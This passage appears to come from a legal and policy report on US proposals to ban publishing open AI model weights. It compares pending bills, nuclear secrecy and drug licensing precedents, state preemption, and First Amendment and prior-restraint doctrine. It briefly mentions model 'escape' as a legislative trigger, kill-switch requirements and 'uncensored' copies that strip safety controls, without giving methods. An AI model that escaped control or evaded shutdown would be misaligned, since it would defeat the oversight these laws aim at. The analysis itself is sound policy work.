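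An unqualified duty to monitor a model's users, repair every copy or recall a faulty version would also rule out open release, because a developer cannot do any of these once the model is published. A general duty of care, which Stan reports that Senate negotiators wanted, would leave the release legal but could make the developer pay for harm done with copies it no longer controls, and insurers might refuse to cover that. Senator Mark Warner has proposed prohibiting software meant to bypass AI safety controls. His proposal would target the people who make and share "uncensored" copies, and the original developer could probably still publish.

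The table uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act and treats the Anthropic draft as reporters described it in October.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Probably only the largest developers | Developers of systems above 10^26 operations | Any person or entity | Developers of the most advanced systems |
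| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk from a bioweapon, cyberattack or escape | Deployment without taking part in testing | Superintelligence, or advanced development during the pause | Lack of a shutdown capability; for an order, catastrophic harm or the ability to cause it |
| Act restricted | Development, deployment or internal use | Release or use | Deployment | Development, deployment, acquisition or distribution | Operating without the means to shut down, or after a shutdown order |
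| Decision-maker | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Energy Department runs the tests but cannot fail a model | A new cabinet-level agency | Homeland Security Secretary |
| Court role | Reviews final orders; hears only constitutional claims before that | Decides whether to block the model | Hears penalty cases | Tries criminal cases | No special role in Crowell & Moring's summary |
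| Penalties | Up to $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison if willful | None named in press reports | At least $1 million a day | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | None named in Crowell & Moring's summary |
| Effect on open weights | Can block a release for 90 days at a time, renewably | Can block a release if a judge agrees in time | Can penalise a release only if the developer avoids testing | Bans release of superintelligence; unclear for other finished models | Could ban release indirectly if the duty covers downloaded copies |
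| Status, early December 2026 | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it | Not introduced; Anthropic promised changes | Not passed | Introduced in both chambers in September; not passed | Introduced; Lieu plans to pursue it in 2027 |

### After the November elections

None of these proposals had become law when voters changed control of Congress. Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, which convenes on January 3, 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026).

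Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes there. President Trump prefers voluntary commitments, and overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Democrats would then need at least 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

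The FRONTIER Act has the broadest declared support. The House sent it to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan, and by mid-November Crowell & Moring counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties. But Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced it with Trahan, had not accepted her changes by December 1, and she may go ahead without him. Losing Obernolte would not stop the bill in a Democratic House, but it could mean losing the votes the bill would need to survive a filibuster or a veto.

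Representative Ted Lieu plans to push the AI Kill Switch Act in the new Congress. Supporters of the Sanders-Casar bill have begun to propose variations on it. Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, reportedly plans a Human Control Over AI Act that would prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards exist. It would also punish company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed also wants to ban superintelligence, and to create an independent safety agency.

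Crowell & Moring omit the Hawley-Blumenthal bill from their account of the leading proposals on frontier safety. Hawley will be in the minority, and the firm mentions him instead for a bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. After criticism of its own draft bill, Anthropic promised to change the draft's treatment of state law and reconsider its risk thresholds. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the critics included advocates who were "viscerally angry". On November 5, Baker Botts still described the bill as an early, private draft.

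Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar wrote another draft bill on catastrophic AI risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. Thune was Senate majority leader when they wrote it and will lose that position in January.

### Nuclear data and secret patents

Congress has restricted private technical information before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, "Restricted Data" means all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material for them, or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. The definition does not depend on who created the information, so a weapon design that a physicist works out at home may be Restricted Data as soon as it is written down. Lawyers call such information "born secret" for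 this reason.

Anyone who discloses Restricted Data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or to benefit a foreign nation faces up to ten years in prison. If the person intended either result, the maximum is life. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens, as the government did in 1979 over a magazine article in *United States v. Progressive*.

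A release ban could copy several parts of the Atomic Energy Act. Congress could prohibit publishing a category of weights from the moment training ends, without requiring an official to identify each model first. The "reason to believe" standard would cover a developer that ignored its own test results. The Act also requires the government to continuously review Restricted Data and declassify what no longer needs protection, and a similar duty would suit models that later releases overtake.

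The main difficulty in using the Atomic Energy Act's Restricted Data rules as a template for a ban is defining which AI models it covers. A lawyer can usually tell whether a document concerns bomb design by reading it, but somebody has to test a model to find out whether it can plan an attack, because the weights file doesn't show this. Restricted Data rules also control who may see the information, while a developer would need to keep using its unpublished model commercially. A ban that followed the Act too closely could make the developer's own online service illegal.

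The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 works through individual orders. The Patent Office can send a patent application to defence agencies for review. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. In ordinary times the order lasts up to one year, and the office can renew it each year if the agency finds that the national interest still requires it. An inventor who knowingly and willfully discloses the invention faces up to two years in prison and loses the patent claim.

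The inventor can appeal to the Commerce Secretary and seek compensation for the damage the order causes. Compensation might suit a release ban, because the developer would be giving something up for the public's benefit. The loss would be hard to calculate for weights the developer meant to give away, but it could be real for a company that expected free weights to bring it customers.

The Patent Office learns about inventions because inventors want patents. A company that publishes weights has no comparable reason to approach the government first, so Congress would have to create one, for example by requiring notice a set number of days before release. The Act's annual renewals would be easier to adopt. They force officials to reconsider old orders, and the FRONTIER Act also requires renewal, but at shorter intervals.

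### Approval of drugs and aircraft

Drug law instead puts the burden of proof on the company, which may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Under the 1938 Act, an application took effect automatically, usually after 60 days, unless the FDA objected. In 1962 Congress required affirmative approval and proof that the drug works. Congress would face the same choice if it required a licence to release model weights. Automatic permission would keep a slow agency from holding up developers, but it could also allow a harmful release that can't be undone, which a rule treating silence as refusal would prevent.

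Drug law also lets a company supply an unapproved drug to qualified researchers for trials. The company files a plan and may begin after 30 days unless the FDA stops it. A ban could similarly set a lighter procedure for sharing weights with vetted laboratories than for releasing them to the public.

The comparison weakens after approval. The FDA can withdraw a drug, and pharmacies will stop dispensing it, but no agency could recall weights that users have already downloaded. Pills also stay as the factory made them, whereas users can retrain a model into something the agency never examined. An approval process for weights would therefore have to cover what users could easily turn the model into, and get it right the first time.

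Aircraft law handles modifications better. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design with a type certificate and must separately approve any major change to that design. Congress could similarly require anyone who substantially retrains a published model to get a new licence. The rule would work for identifiable companies but would be hard to apply to thousands of hobbyists.

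The FAA also lets manufacturers' employees do part of the certification work on its behalf. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress tightened the FAA's control over those employees. Bills that rely on private assessors for AI models risk a similar conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays the assessor. The FAA was able to ground the 737 MAX in the United States for 20 months while Boeing repaired it, but no agency could withdraw every copy of a model after its weights were published.

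### State laws

A federal ban would also have to settle what states may do. If California banned publishing weights, its ban could affect the whole country, because a developer cannot easily keep a public download out of one state. The developer could argue that California was regulating business in other states, but *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) weakened that argument. In that case, the Supreme Court let California forbid the sale of pork from farms that broke its animal welfare rules, although most of the farms were in other states.

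Congress can override, or preempt, state laws, but recent attempts to do so have lost support. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 discussion draft would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Their July bill was narrower, and on November 19 Trahan proposed letting states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does.

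The July text of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. The auditing clause includes any requirement to obtain approval as a condition of releasing a model, so a state could not require a release licence to reduce catastrophic risk. The text does not clearly cover a flat state ban on releasing open weights that offers no approval. A developer would argue that such a ban conflicts with the federal scheme, but Congress could avoid the dispute by adding publication of weights to the preempted subjects.

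A federal minimum, or "floor", would let a state ban models that federal law allows. A federal "ceiling" would give developers one national rule but prevent states from responding if Congress set the threshold too high. The case for a ceiling is stronger for publication than for most other AI rules, because under a floor the strictest state would in practice decide for the others. Congress could still let states punish people who use a published model to commit crimes.

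### The clauses of a complete ban

A bill that covered everything would need at least eleven clauses, each with one main choice for Congress.

- Findings would state the danger and the evidence for it. Congress has to choose between foreign misuse and harm from anyone, including Americans. Only the wider finding properly supports a ban on domestic release.
- Definitions would identify the forbidden act and the people who can commit it. The choice is whether to cover only the developer's first posting or also knowing reposting by others.
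- The threshold could be a fixed figure in the statute or a standard that an agency updates. If the agency can change it, Congress should let the agency lower it as well as raise it.
- The operative clause could prohibit publication outright or prohibit it without a licence. An outright prohibition needs fewer staff, but a licence lets harmless models through and is easier to justify.
- Exceptions could apply automatically to listed groups, such as government laboratories and vetted testers, or require permission in each case. Automatic exceptions are faster but need strict terms on security and further sharing.
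- The decision-maker could be an existing department or a new agency. Commerce has an AI testing centre but also promotes American industry. The Energy Department has experience with classified weapons work, and a new agency might take years to start.
- Deadlines would bind both the developer and the government. Congress must decide whether a missed government deadline permits the release or blocks it.
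- Judicial review could come before a restriction, as in Anthropic's draft, or after it, as in the FRONTIER Act. Acting first is safer when the upload is hours away, while a judge's prior approval gives the developer more protection from error.
- Penalties could depend on the company's revenue or be a fixed sum for each violation. Daily fines fit poorly, because the damage happens on the first day. The law should also state whether each download is a separate violation, and it could reserve prison for people who knowingly break the ban.
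- The preemption clause would choose between a floor and a ceiling and should mention the publication of weights expressly.
- A sunset could end the whole ban on a fixed date or end each model's restriction unless officials renew it. A general sunset is risky because Congress can miss its own deadline. It did so on June 12, 2026, when a major foreign surveillance law, Section 702, lapsed after repeated deadlock, as Lau and colleagues report. Intelligence agencies expected to continue under existing certifications until March 2027. A release ban would need a similar bridge, because weights published during even a short gap would stay public.

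## Whether model weights are protected speech

If Congress passed a release ban, developers would argue that publishing weights is speech protected by the First Amendment. A court would first decide whether the First Amendment applies to the act at all, a question lawyers call coverage. Bank robbery, for example, is not covered, even if the robber means it as a protest. If publishing weights is not covered, a ban would need only a rational basis, which almost any safety law has.

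If the First Amendment applies, the court must decide how closely to examine the ban. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that the law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and does not burden much more speech than necessary. Under strict scrutiny, the usual test for laws that restrict speech based on its content, the government must show that the law uses the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. Laws often survive intermediate scrutiny but seldom survive strict scrutiny, so the choice of test may decide the case.

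### Encryption code and DVD code

The slogan "code is speech" comes mostly from three appeals court cases decided between 1999 and 2001. Judge Krause re-examined them for the Third Circuit in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) and found that they support a narrower claim than the slogan.

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish its source code and a paper describing it, but the export rules required a licence. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him. The majority found that cryptographers used source code, the form that people write and read, to state their ideas precisely, test them and review one another's work. It expressed no opinion on object code, the form a computer runs, because the record did not show how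 people used it to communicate.

*Bernstein* is the best known of the three cases but the weakest authority. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case before more judges, and the rehearing never took place. No court has to follow the opinion, though a judge may still find its reasoning persuasive.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) remains binding on federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and compared it to a musical score, which most people also cannot read. The court did not ask how Junger's readers would use his code. It said the code's function mattered only when a judge applied intermediate scrutiny, and sent the case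 back without deciding whether the export rules would pass that test.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued Eric Corley, a magazine publisher, for posting the source and object code of a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. They sued under a copyright law that forbids distributing such tools. The Second Circuit held that commands to a computer are never speech, while a program given to an ordinary user may be, depending on whether it engages the user's mind. It also held that code, including object code, is speech when one programmer sends it to another. The court still ruled against Corley, applying intermediate scrutiny and upholding the restriction because it was aimed at what the program could do. *Corley* binds federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

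None of these cases left a binding appellate judgment that struck down a limit on publishing code. A developer who relied on them might persuade a court that the First Amendment applies and then lose under intermediate scrutiny, as Corley did.

### The gun-printing files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a plastic pistol with no serial number. The federal government tried to stop it with export controls. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend those controls while the company's lawsuit continued. The majority relied on the government's interest in national security and did not decide whether the files were speech.

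The company and the federal government later settled. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts that in 2018 New Jersey's attorney general told the company to stop distributing the files, and the state legislature made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who is not a licensed gun manufacturer.

On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit unanimously rejected the company's challenge. Krause wrote that the First Amendment can cover code, but courts cannot assume it does, because code is "inherently functional". Anyone claiming protection must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. A court should look at the code's technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what it communicates. She rejected *Junger*'s comparison with music, because playing a score is always expression, while some code only performs a task.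 If all code counted as expression, she reasoned, laws against ransomware would be suspect just because ransomware is code.

Defense Distributed lost because its complaint was too vague. It listed file formats and claimed that every file had technical, artistic and political value, but did not explain what each one communicated or which ones the law forbade. The trial judge had invited the company to add those facts, and it declined. The Third Circuit therefore did not choose a level of scrutiny or hold that gun files can never be speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) interprets the decision as improving technology companies' chances if judges find their code expressive enough.

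The company has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) argues that the Third Circuit's rule conflicts with *Junger*, under which a court considers what code does only after deciding that the First Amendment covers it. The petition also cites *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2022), in which the D.C. Circuit described writing code as protected speech, although nobody in that case disputed the point. Two weeks after the Third Circuit's ruling, a federal judge in Florida applied the same factors in *CTRLPew v. Chiu* and denied temporary relief.

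New Jersey at first waived its right to answer the petition, but the justices asked for a response, and the state filed one on November 25. The Supreme Court's docket, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), showed no decision by December 2 on whether to take the case. If the justices take it, they may still say nothing about code, because the petition also raises the question of whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey.

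### No ruling on weights yet

No court appears to have decided whether publishing model weights is speech, which test would apply to a ban, or whether a ban would pass it. Krause's survey of the case law cited no such ruling, nor did Blackman and Flores in August, though they had reason to look for one. Legion LegalTech's suit over the Anthropic letter ended before a judge ruled on any similar question.

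Model weights are hard to classify as either source code or object code, because nobody writes them and they are not a list of commands. Krause acknowledged a similar difficulty with gun-design files but left it to be resolved in a case with better facts.

A company that posts a finished model for customers to run would have a weak claim to First Amendment coverage under the Third Circuit's factors. A research laboratory might do better if it showed that it publishes weights from successive stages of training so that other scientists can study how abilities develop, and that those scientists report their findings. Awkwardly, two developers could then publish equally dangerous models and only one could invoke the First Amendment. A government lawyer defending a ban should therefore assume that at least some developers will establish coverage.

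Even if the Supreme Court endorsed *Junger*, the ruling might not help every developer. *Junger* protects source code because programmers read it, and they do not read weights in the same way.

### Instructions to a machine or a record of human expression

The best-known argument against coverage is Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). He compares a toy model's source code with its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert cannot tell what the weights mean without running the model or analysing it with other software. He concludes that weights serve mainly as instructions to a machine. He also borrows the law professor Orin Kerr's example of a new padlock, which is not speech even if handing it to someone is the best way to explain it.

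*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) argues that weights are data rather than instructions, which algorithms supply. It also argues that weights can be protected speech even though people cannot read them directly, since people cannot read the marks on a CD-ROM either.

Paradis goes further for language models. He thinks laws aimed at their size, creation or distribution should face strict scrutiny, because developers choose which human expression to train them on and how much weight to give it, much as an editor does. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. He does not extend this argument to models of things like protein folding, which he assumes have only the protection of ordinary scientific data.

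Paradis is right that an unreadable file can contain speech. But a model's weights, unlike a CD of somebody's recording, can produce sentences that nobody has written or approved. Paradis accepts that a language model is much further from its sources than a compressed file is. He argues that this difference does not matter under existing law, but a court facing the question for the first time might decide that it does.

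He relies mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which a Supreme Court majority described a social media company's selection and ranking of other people's posts as expression. The Florida and Texas laws in that case would have overridden the companies' choices about which views to carry. A ban on publishing models that help people make weapons, by contrast, would still let a developer choose whether to train on Fox, MSNBC or both. The majority also did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted in a concurring opinion that every choice an AI system makes is some person's expression.

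The holding in *Moody* would help the government. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the laws' full range of applications. To get an entire release ban struck down, developers would have to show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. A laboratory releasing an unusually expressive model would do better to challenge the ban only as it applies to that model.

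Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models, because people write, read and discuss them, but probably does not protect the weights. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose plans communicate ideas between architects and engineers but whose lift shafts and fire exits are purely functional.

Mark and Scher also liken weights to object code. The Ninth Circuit left open in *Bernstein* whether object code is speech, although Mark and Scher say it refused to treat it as speech. *Corley* protects object code that programmers send each other. The pair's better argument is that engineers do not discuss a model number by number. Researchers who study what a model has learned would answer that they need the numbers for that work and exchange weights as other scientists exchange data. Mark and Scher's view of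 algorithms is a reason to leave training code and research papers out of a ban.

### Why a model's answers are a separate question

Peter Salib, a law professor, has argued that the First Amendment does not protect an AI system's outputs. He summarises the argument with Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. A developer designs a chatbot to be able to say almost anything, including things that nobody at the company knows or believes. For example, ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, although OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing about them. On this view, ChatGPT's answer is not a message from one person to another.

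Mark and Scher take a different view of outputs. They think a person who uses a chatbot to write a pamphlet is speaking with the help of a tool, even if the wording surprises him. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida was not persuaded at an early stage of the case that a chatbot's words were speech. The parties settled, so no appeals court reviewed the question.

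A release ban would take away one tool for producing speech, much as a safety rule might ban one kind of printing press. Even if the Supreme Court held that a model's answers are fully protected, the ban would not censor them, because the developer could still sell access to the model. The First Amendment does limit rules on such tools. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. But courts would probably apply a more lenient test to a general rule about dangerous equipment than to a rule about what newspapers may print.

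If the Court decided instead that a model's answers are never speech, publishing weights might still be expressive. A scientist might publish them to report the result of an experiment, and Rozenshtein accepts that someone could publish them as a protest against AI regulation. The First Amendment would apply to that protest, though he expects the government to win under intermediate scrutiny.

Rozenshtein concedes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even though nobody reads its object code, because people have a right to play the game. A developer could argue that the same applies to weights, since people need them to run the model themselves. Rozenshtein replies that most people use closed models or reach open ones through the cloud, so they do not need a copy. This is true of most users, but those who download weights for privacy do need one.

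### The right to receive information

Barthold (2026) makes the most forceful defence of users' rights in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom. He argues that a chatbot's readers have rights whether or not the chatbot can have them. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the Post Office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In *Smith v. California* (1959), it held that a state could not make a bookseller strictly liable for an obscene book in his shop, because the bookseller would then stock only books he had checked and the public would lose access to lawful ones.

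Barthold also relies on editorial control. AI companies select training data and decide what their models should refuse, which he compares to organising a parade. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the Supreme Court protected a parade as expression even though its organisers admitted many groups with different messages.

Barthold is writing about outputs, but both arguments could be adapted to weights. *Lamont* would be most useful against a ban on acquiring models, like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill, especially if the government used it to keep Americans from downloading Chinese models. *Smith* adds a constitutional reason not to make hosts such as Hugging Face strictly liable. The editorial argument is weaker against a release ban, because developers who release weights openly give up much of the control that Barthold describes.

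Mark and Scher respond to the argument about readers that a falling tree does not speak just because someone hears it. Someone who downloads a model to control laboratory equipment is acquiring a machine rather than receiving a message. The right to receive information also has limits. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protected a man who kept obscene films at home, but Barthold notes that the Court later let states punish the private possession of child sexual abuse material. A court could accept that downloaders have First Amendment rights and still apply intermediate scrutiny to a law that leaves them other ways to get the same lawful information. According to the Lawfare article, courts would probably apply that test to most rules on tools for expression.

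### A ban tied to a bioweapons test

Suppose Congress forbids anyone to publish a language model's weights if the model raises people's success rate in a laboratory trial by at least 20 percentage points. The trial uses a harmless substitute for a dangerous pathogen. One group of people with basic training uses the model without its safeguards, and the comparison group uses search engines and the models already available to download. The developer may still sell online access to the model with safeguards, and may send the weights to vetted laboratories.

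If the case reached the Supreme Court, the justices might avoid deciding whether the First Amendment covers model weights. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), they assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied to a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it shut down in the United States. They then upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny because Congress was worried about China's access to users' data, regardless of what users said in their videos. The government would argue that the biology test is also content-neutral, since it measures what people can do with a model, not the opinions in its output.

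The developer would have a good argument that *Corley* is different. The program in that case unlocked a DVD whether or not anyone understood it, but a novice who gets advice about a pathogen has to read it, understand it and decide to act, so the danger comes from what the text tells him. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a test more demanding than ordinary intermediate scrutiny to a law against aiding foreign terrorist groups, because whether the law barred the challengers from giving advice depended on what they wanted to say. The developer would argue that the biology test also depends on the content of the model's advice. A ban based on hacking skills would be easier to call content-neutral if the model carried out the attack itself, with no human reader involved.

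The government would reply that its ban restricts the release of a file without restricting discussion of any subject. Anyone could still publish the same biology in a book, and the developer could still discuss it. A court that followed *Corley* would probably accept this argument and apply intermediate scrutiny, but *Holder* makes the result uncertain.

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) gives the government another argument. Texas required pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, and the Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3 under intermediate scrutiny. The majority reasoned that the state could keep the material from children and that the burden on adults was incidental. Officials could argue that they may likewise keep weapons assistance from would-be attackers, and that any burden on lawful users is also incidental. However, adults in Texas could still see the material by proving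 their age, while ordinary users would have no way to get the banned weights. *Paxton* therefore supports limiting the weights to vetted people better than it supports a flat ban.

### What the government would have to prove under intermediate scrutiny

The usual test for a law that restricts expression only incidentally comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. The government must have the power to pass the law, and the law must further an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression. The law may restrict speech no more than is essential to that interest.

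Congress could rely on its power over commerce, but if an agency's authority to issue an order were doubtful, a court might strike the order down on that ground before considering any evidence about the model. Preventing a biological weapon attack is plainly an important interest, and it is unrelated to disapproval of anyone's ideas.

The government would also have to show that the danger is real. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court said that officials who restrict speech must show that the harms are more than conjecture and that the law will reduce them. The trial in the example would be much better evidence than exam scores, particularly if a second team got a similar result. Without evidence like that, the developer could cite NTIA's 2024 finding that existing models gave no more help with such weapons than the internet did.

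Congress would not have to wait for an attack before banning releases, because in *TikTok* the justices gave considerable weight to Congress's predictions about national security. They also decided the case without relying on the classified evidence the government had submitted, so supporters of a release ban should put their evidence on the public record where they safely can.

The example's narrow scope helps it on the question of fit. It covers only models that have crossed the danger threshold, and it still allows online access, research papers and vetted sharing. A ban on every model trained with more than 10^26 operations would be harder to defend, since it would cover models that nobody had shown to be dangerous.

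Under intermediate scrutiny, the government does not have to choose the least restrictive method, but it cannot ignore alternatives. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down 35-foot buffer zones around abortion clinics because Massachusetts had not seriously tried narrower measures. The developer would suggest removing dangerous material from the training data, screening orders for synthetic DNA or delaying the release while laboratories prepared. The government would need to explain, with some evidence, why these would not be enough.

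The Lawfare article argues that a carefully written safety law would survive a First Amendment challenge. It compares such a law to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it temporarily prevents protesters from burning effigies. Under the article's reasoning, the result would likely be different if regulators rejected every application unread or deliberately set a standard that no model could meet. The model-release ban in the example avoids both faults and would probably survive if supported by solid trial results.

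### What strict scrutiny would add

Courts would accept that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. The dispute would be over whether the government could prove the danger and whether a less restrictive measure would be enough. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children. The state's studies found a correlation between the games and aggression but did not show that the games caused it, and the law did not restrict other violent entertainment.

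A controlled trial partly answers that objection because it can show that the model caused the difference in success. But a trial with few volunteers and a harmless substitute does not prove that a real attacker would succeed, since he might still be unable to get the materials or keep his work hidden. The government would also need evidence on those obstacles and a measured effect clearly larger than the margin of error.

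The government would also have to show that each less restrictive measure would fail. Examiners could test the filtering of training data by fine-tuning the filtered model and checking whether the dangerous ability returned. To rule out screening of DNA orders, officials would need to show that an attacker could find a supplier who does not screen. Punishing misuse is clearly weaker because it comes after the attack. Still, a judge might ask why a temporary delay would not be enough in place of a permanent ban.

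Paradis notes that national security laws have sometimes survived strict scrutiny. The government won *Holder* under the more demanding test, partly because the Court deferred to Congress and the executive on terrorism, and partly because people could still speak independently in support of the same groups. A court could show similar deference to a release ban that did not restrict papers, criticism or online access.

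Foreign models would be the hardest problem because they could leave the ban with little to prevent. The test in the example compares each new model with those already public, but only once. If an equally capable foreign model were released later, the American model would stay banned unless Congress required a new test each year.

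## Procedures a release licence would need

A release ban can pass the scrutiny tests and still be struck down because of how officials apply it. If publishing weights counts as speech, requiring developers to get permission first is a prior restraint, which courts presume is unconstitutional. Courts have allowed a few prior restraints, mostly where a judge could quickly review the official's decision, and a drafter can learn from those cases fairly precisely what a release licence needs.

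### Why advance restraint is harder to justify

English law required printers to get a licence until 1695, and Americans wrote the First Amendment with that system in mind. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to strike down a law that had let a judge shut down a Minneapolis newspaper as a public nuisance. The state could not silence the paper in advance, though people it had defamed could still sue. The Court mentioned a few exceptions, such as wartime reports of when troopships would sail.

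The objection to licensing speech is partly practical. A prosecutor who wants to punish a publication has to prove a case after the public has seen it, whereas a speaker who needs a licence has to stay silent until an official decides. The U.S. Supreme Court also warned in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, that a censor may be less responsive to free speech than a judge because "the censor's business is to censor". Maryland's highest court had overruled the state's film board in every reported case.

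A flat ban enforced by penalties might avoid some of these objections. In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court described prior restraints as orders that forbid communication in advance, which does not cover a law that only punishes people afterwards. Mark and Scher count statutory prohibitions as "classic" prior restraints and think a licence is safer. *Alexander* supports the narrower definition, but that may not help the government much, because it would need an injunction to stop an upload, and an injunction is a prior restraint under either definition.

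Courts prefer punishing speech after publication to blocking it beforehand, but that preference is harder to justify for open weights. A newspaper that prints a libel can publish a correction and pay damages, but no court can retrieve weights that help someone make a pathogen once they are released. Even so, the Supreme Court has refused to stop newspapers from publishing secrets, which is also irreversible. The government therefore has to show that the harm would be grave and imminent as well as permanent.

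### The Pentagon Papers and the hydrogen bomb

On June 13, 1971, *The New York Times* began printing parts of a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. Two days later, a judge temporarily ordered it to stop. *The Washington Post* then began publishing from the same study, and the government sued it too. On June 30, in *New York Times v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the government had not justified stopping either paper.

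The short majority opinion in New York Times Co. v. United States set no test for when a court may block publication. The best-known test comes from Justice Potter Stewart's concurrence, joined only by Justice Byron White, which said disclosure must "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. White and Justice Thurgood Marshall also stressed that Congress had not authorised injunctions against publication. The case is therefore a serious obstacle to an executive order against publishing weights, and a lesser one to a statute that clearly gives courts the power to issue such injunctions.

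A statute was decisive in 1979, when the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, records that Judge Robert Warren heard both sides before he issued a temporary order on March 9, and that he scheduled a fuller hearing for a week later to keep the order in force as briefly as possible.

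The magazine argued that everything in the article was already public. Warren hoped for a compromise, but the editors refused to negotiate over press freedom. According to a report in The Press, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979), he said he had wanted to avoid a case that might set "a dangerous precedent". He then blocked publication, accepting that the article was not a complete set of instructions but finding that it could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He also distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, which were historical documents that no comparable statute covered.

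In September, while the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much the same information, and the government gave up its case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1. Parker (2009) notes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that the magazine published the article in November, but Warren's opinion still influences decisions on classified information. The opinion is only persuasive authority because no higher court ruled on it.

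### How far weights resemble a bomb design

Weights may be more dangerous than Morland's article, because a person with a modest computer might use an open model for a cyberattack the same day, while a country that read the article still needed plutonium, factories and trained engineers. If Warren could call the harm from the article "immediate", a court could say the same of a model that reliably breaks into defended networks. Biological attacks would be harder to fit into Stewart's test, since an attacker would still need materials and laboratory skill.

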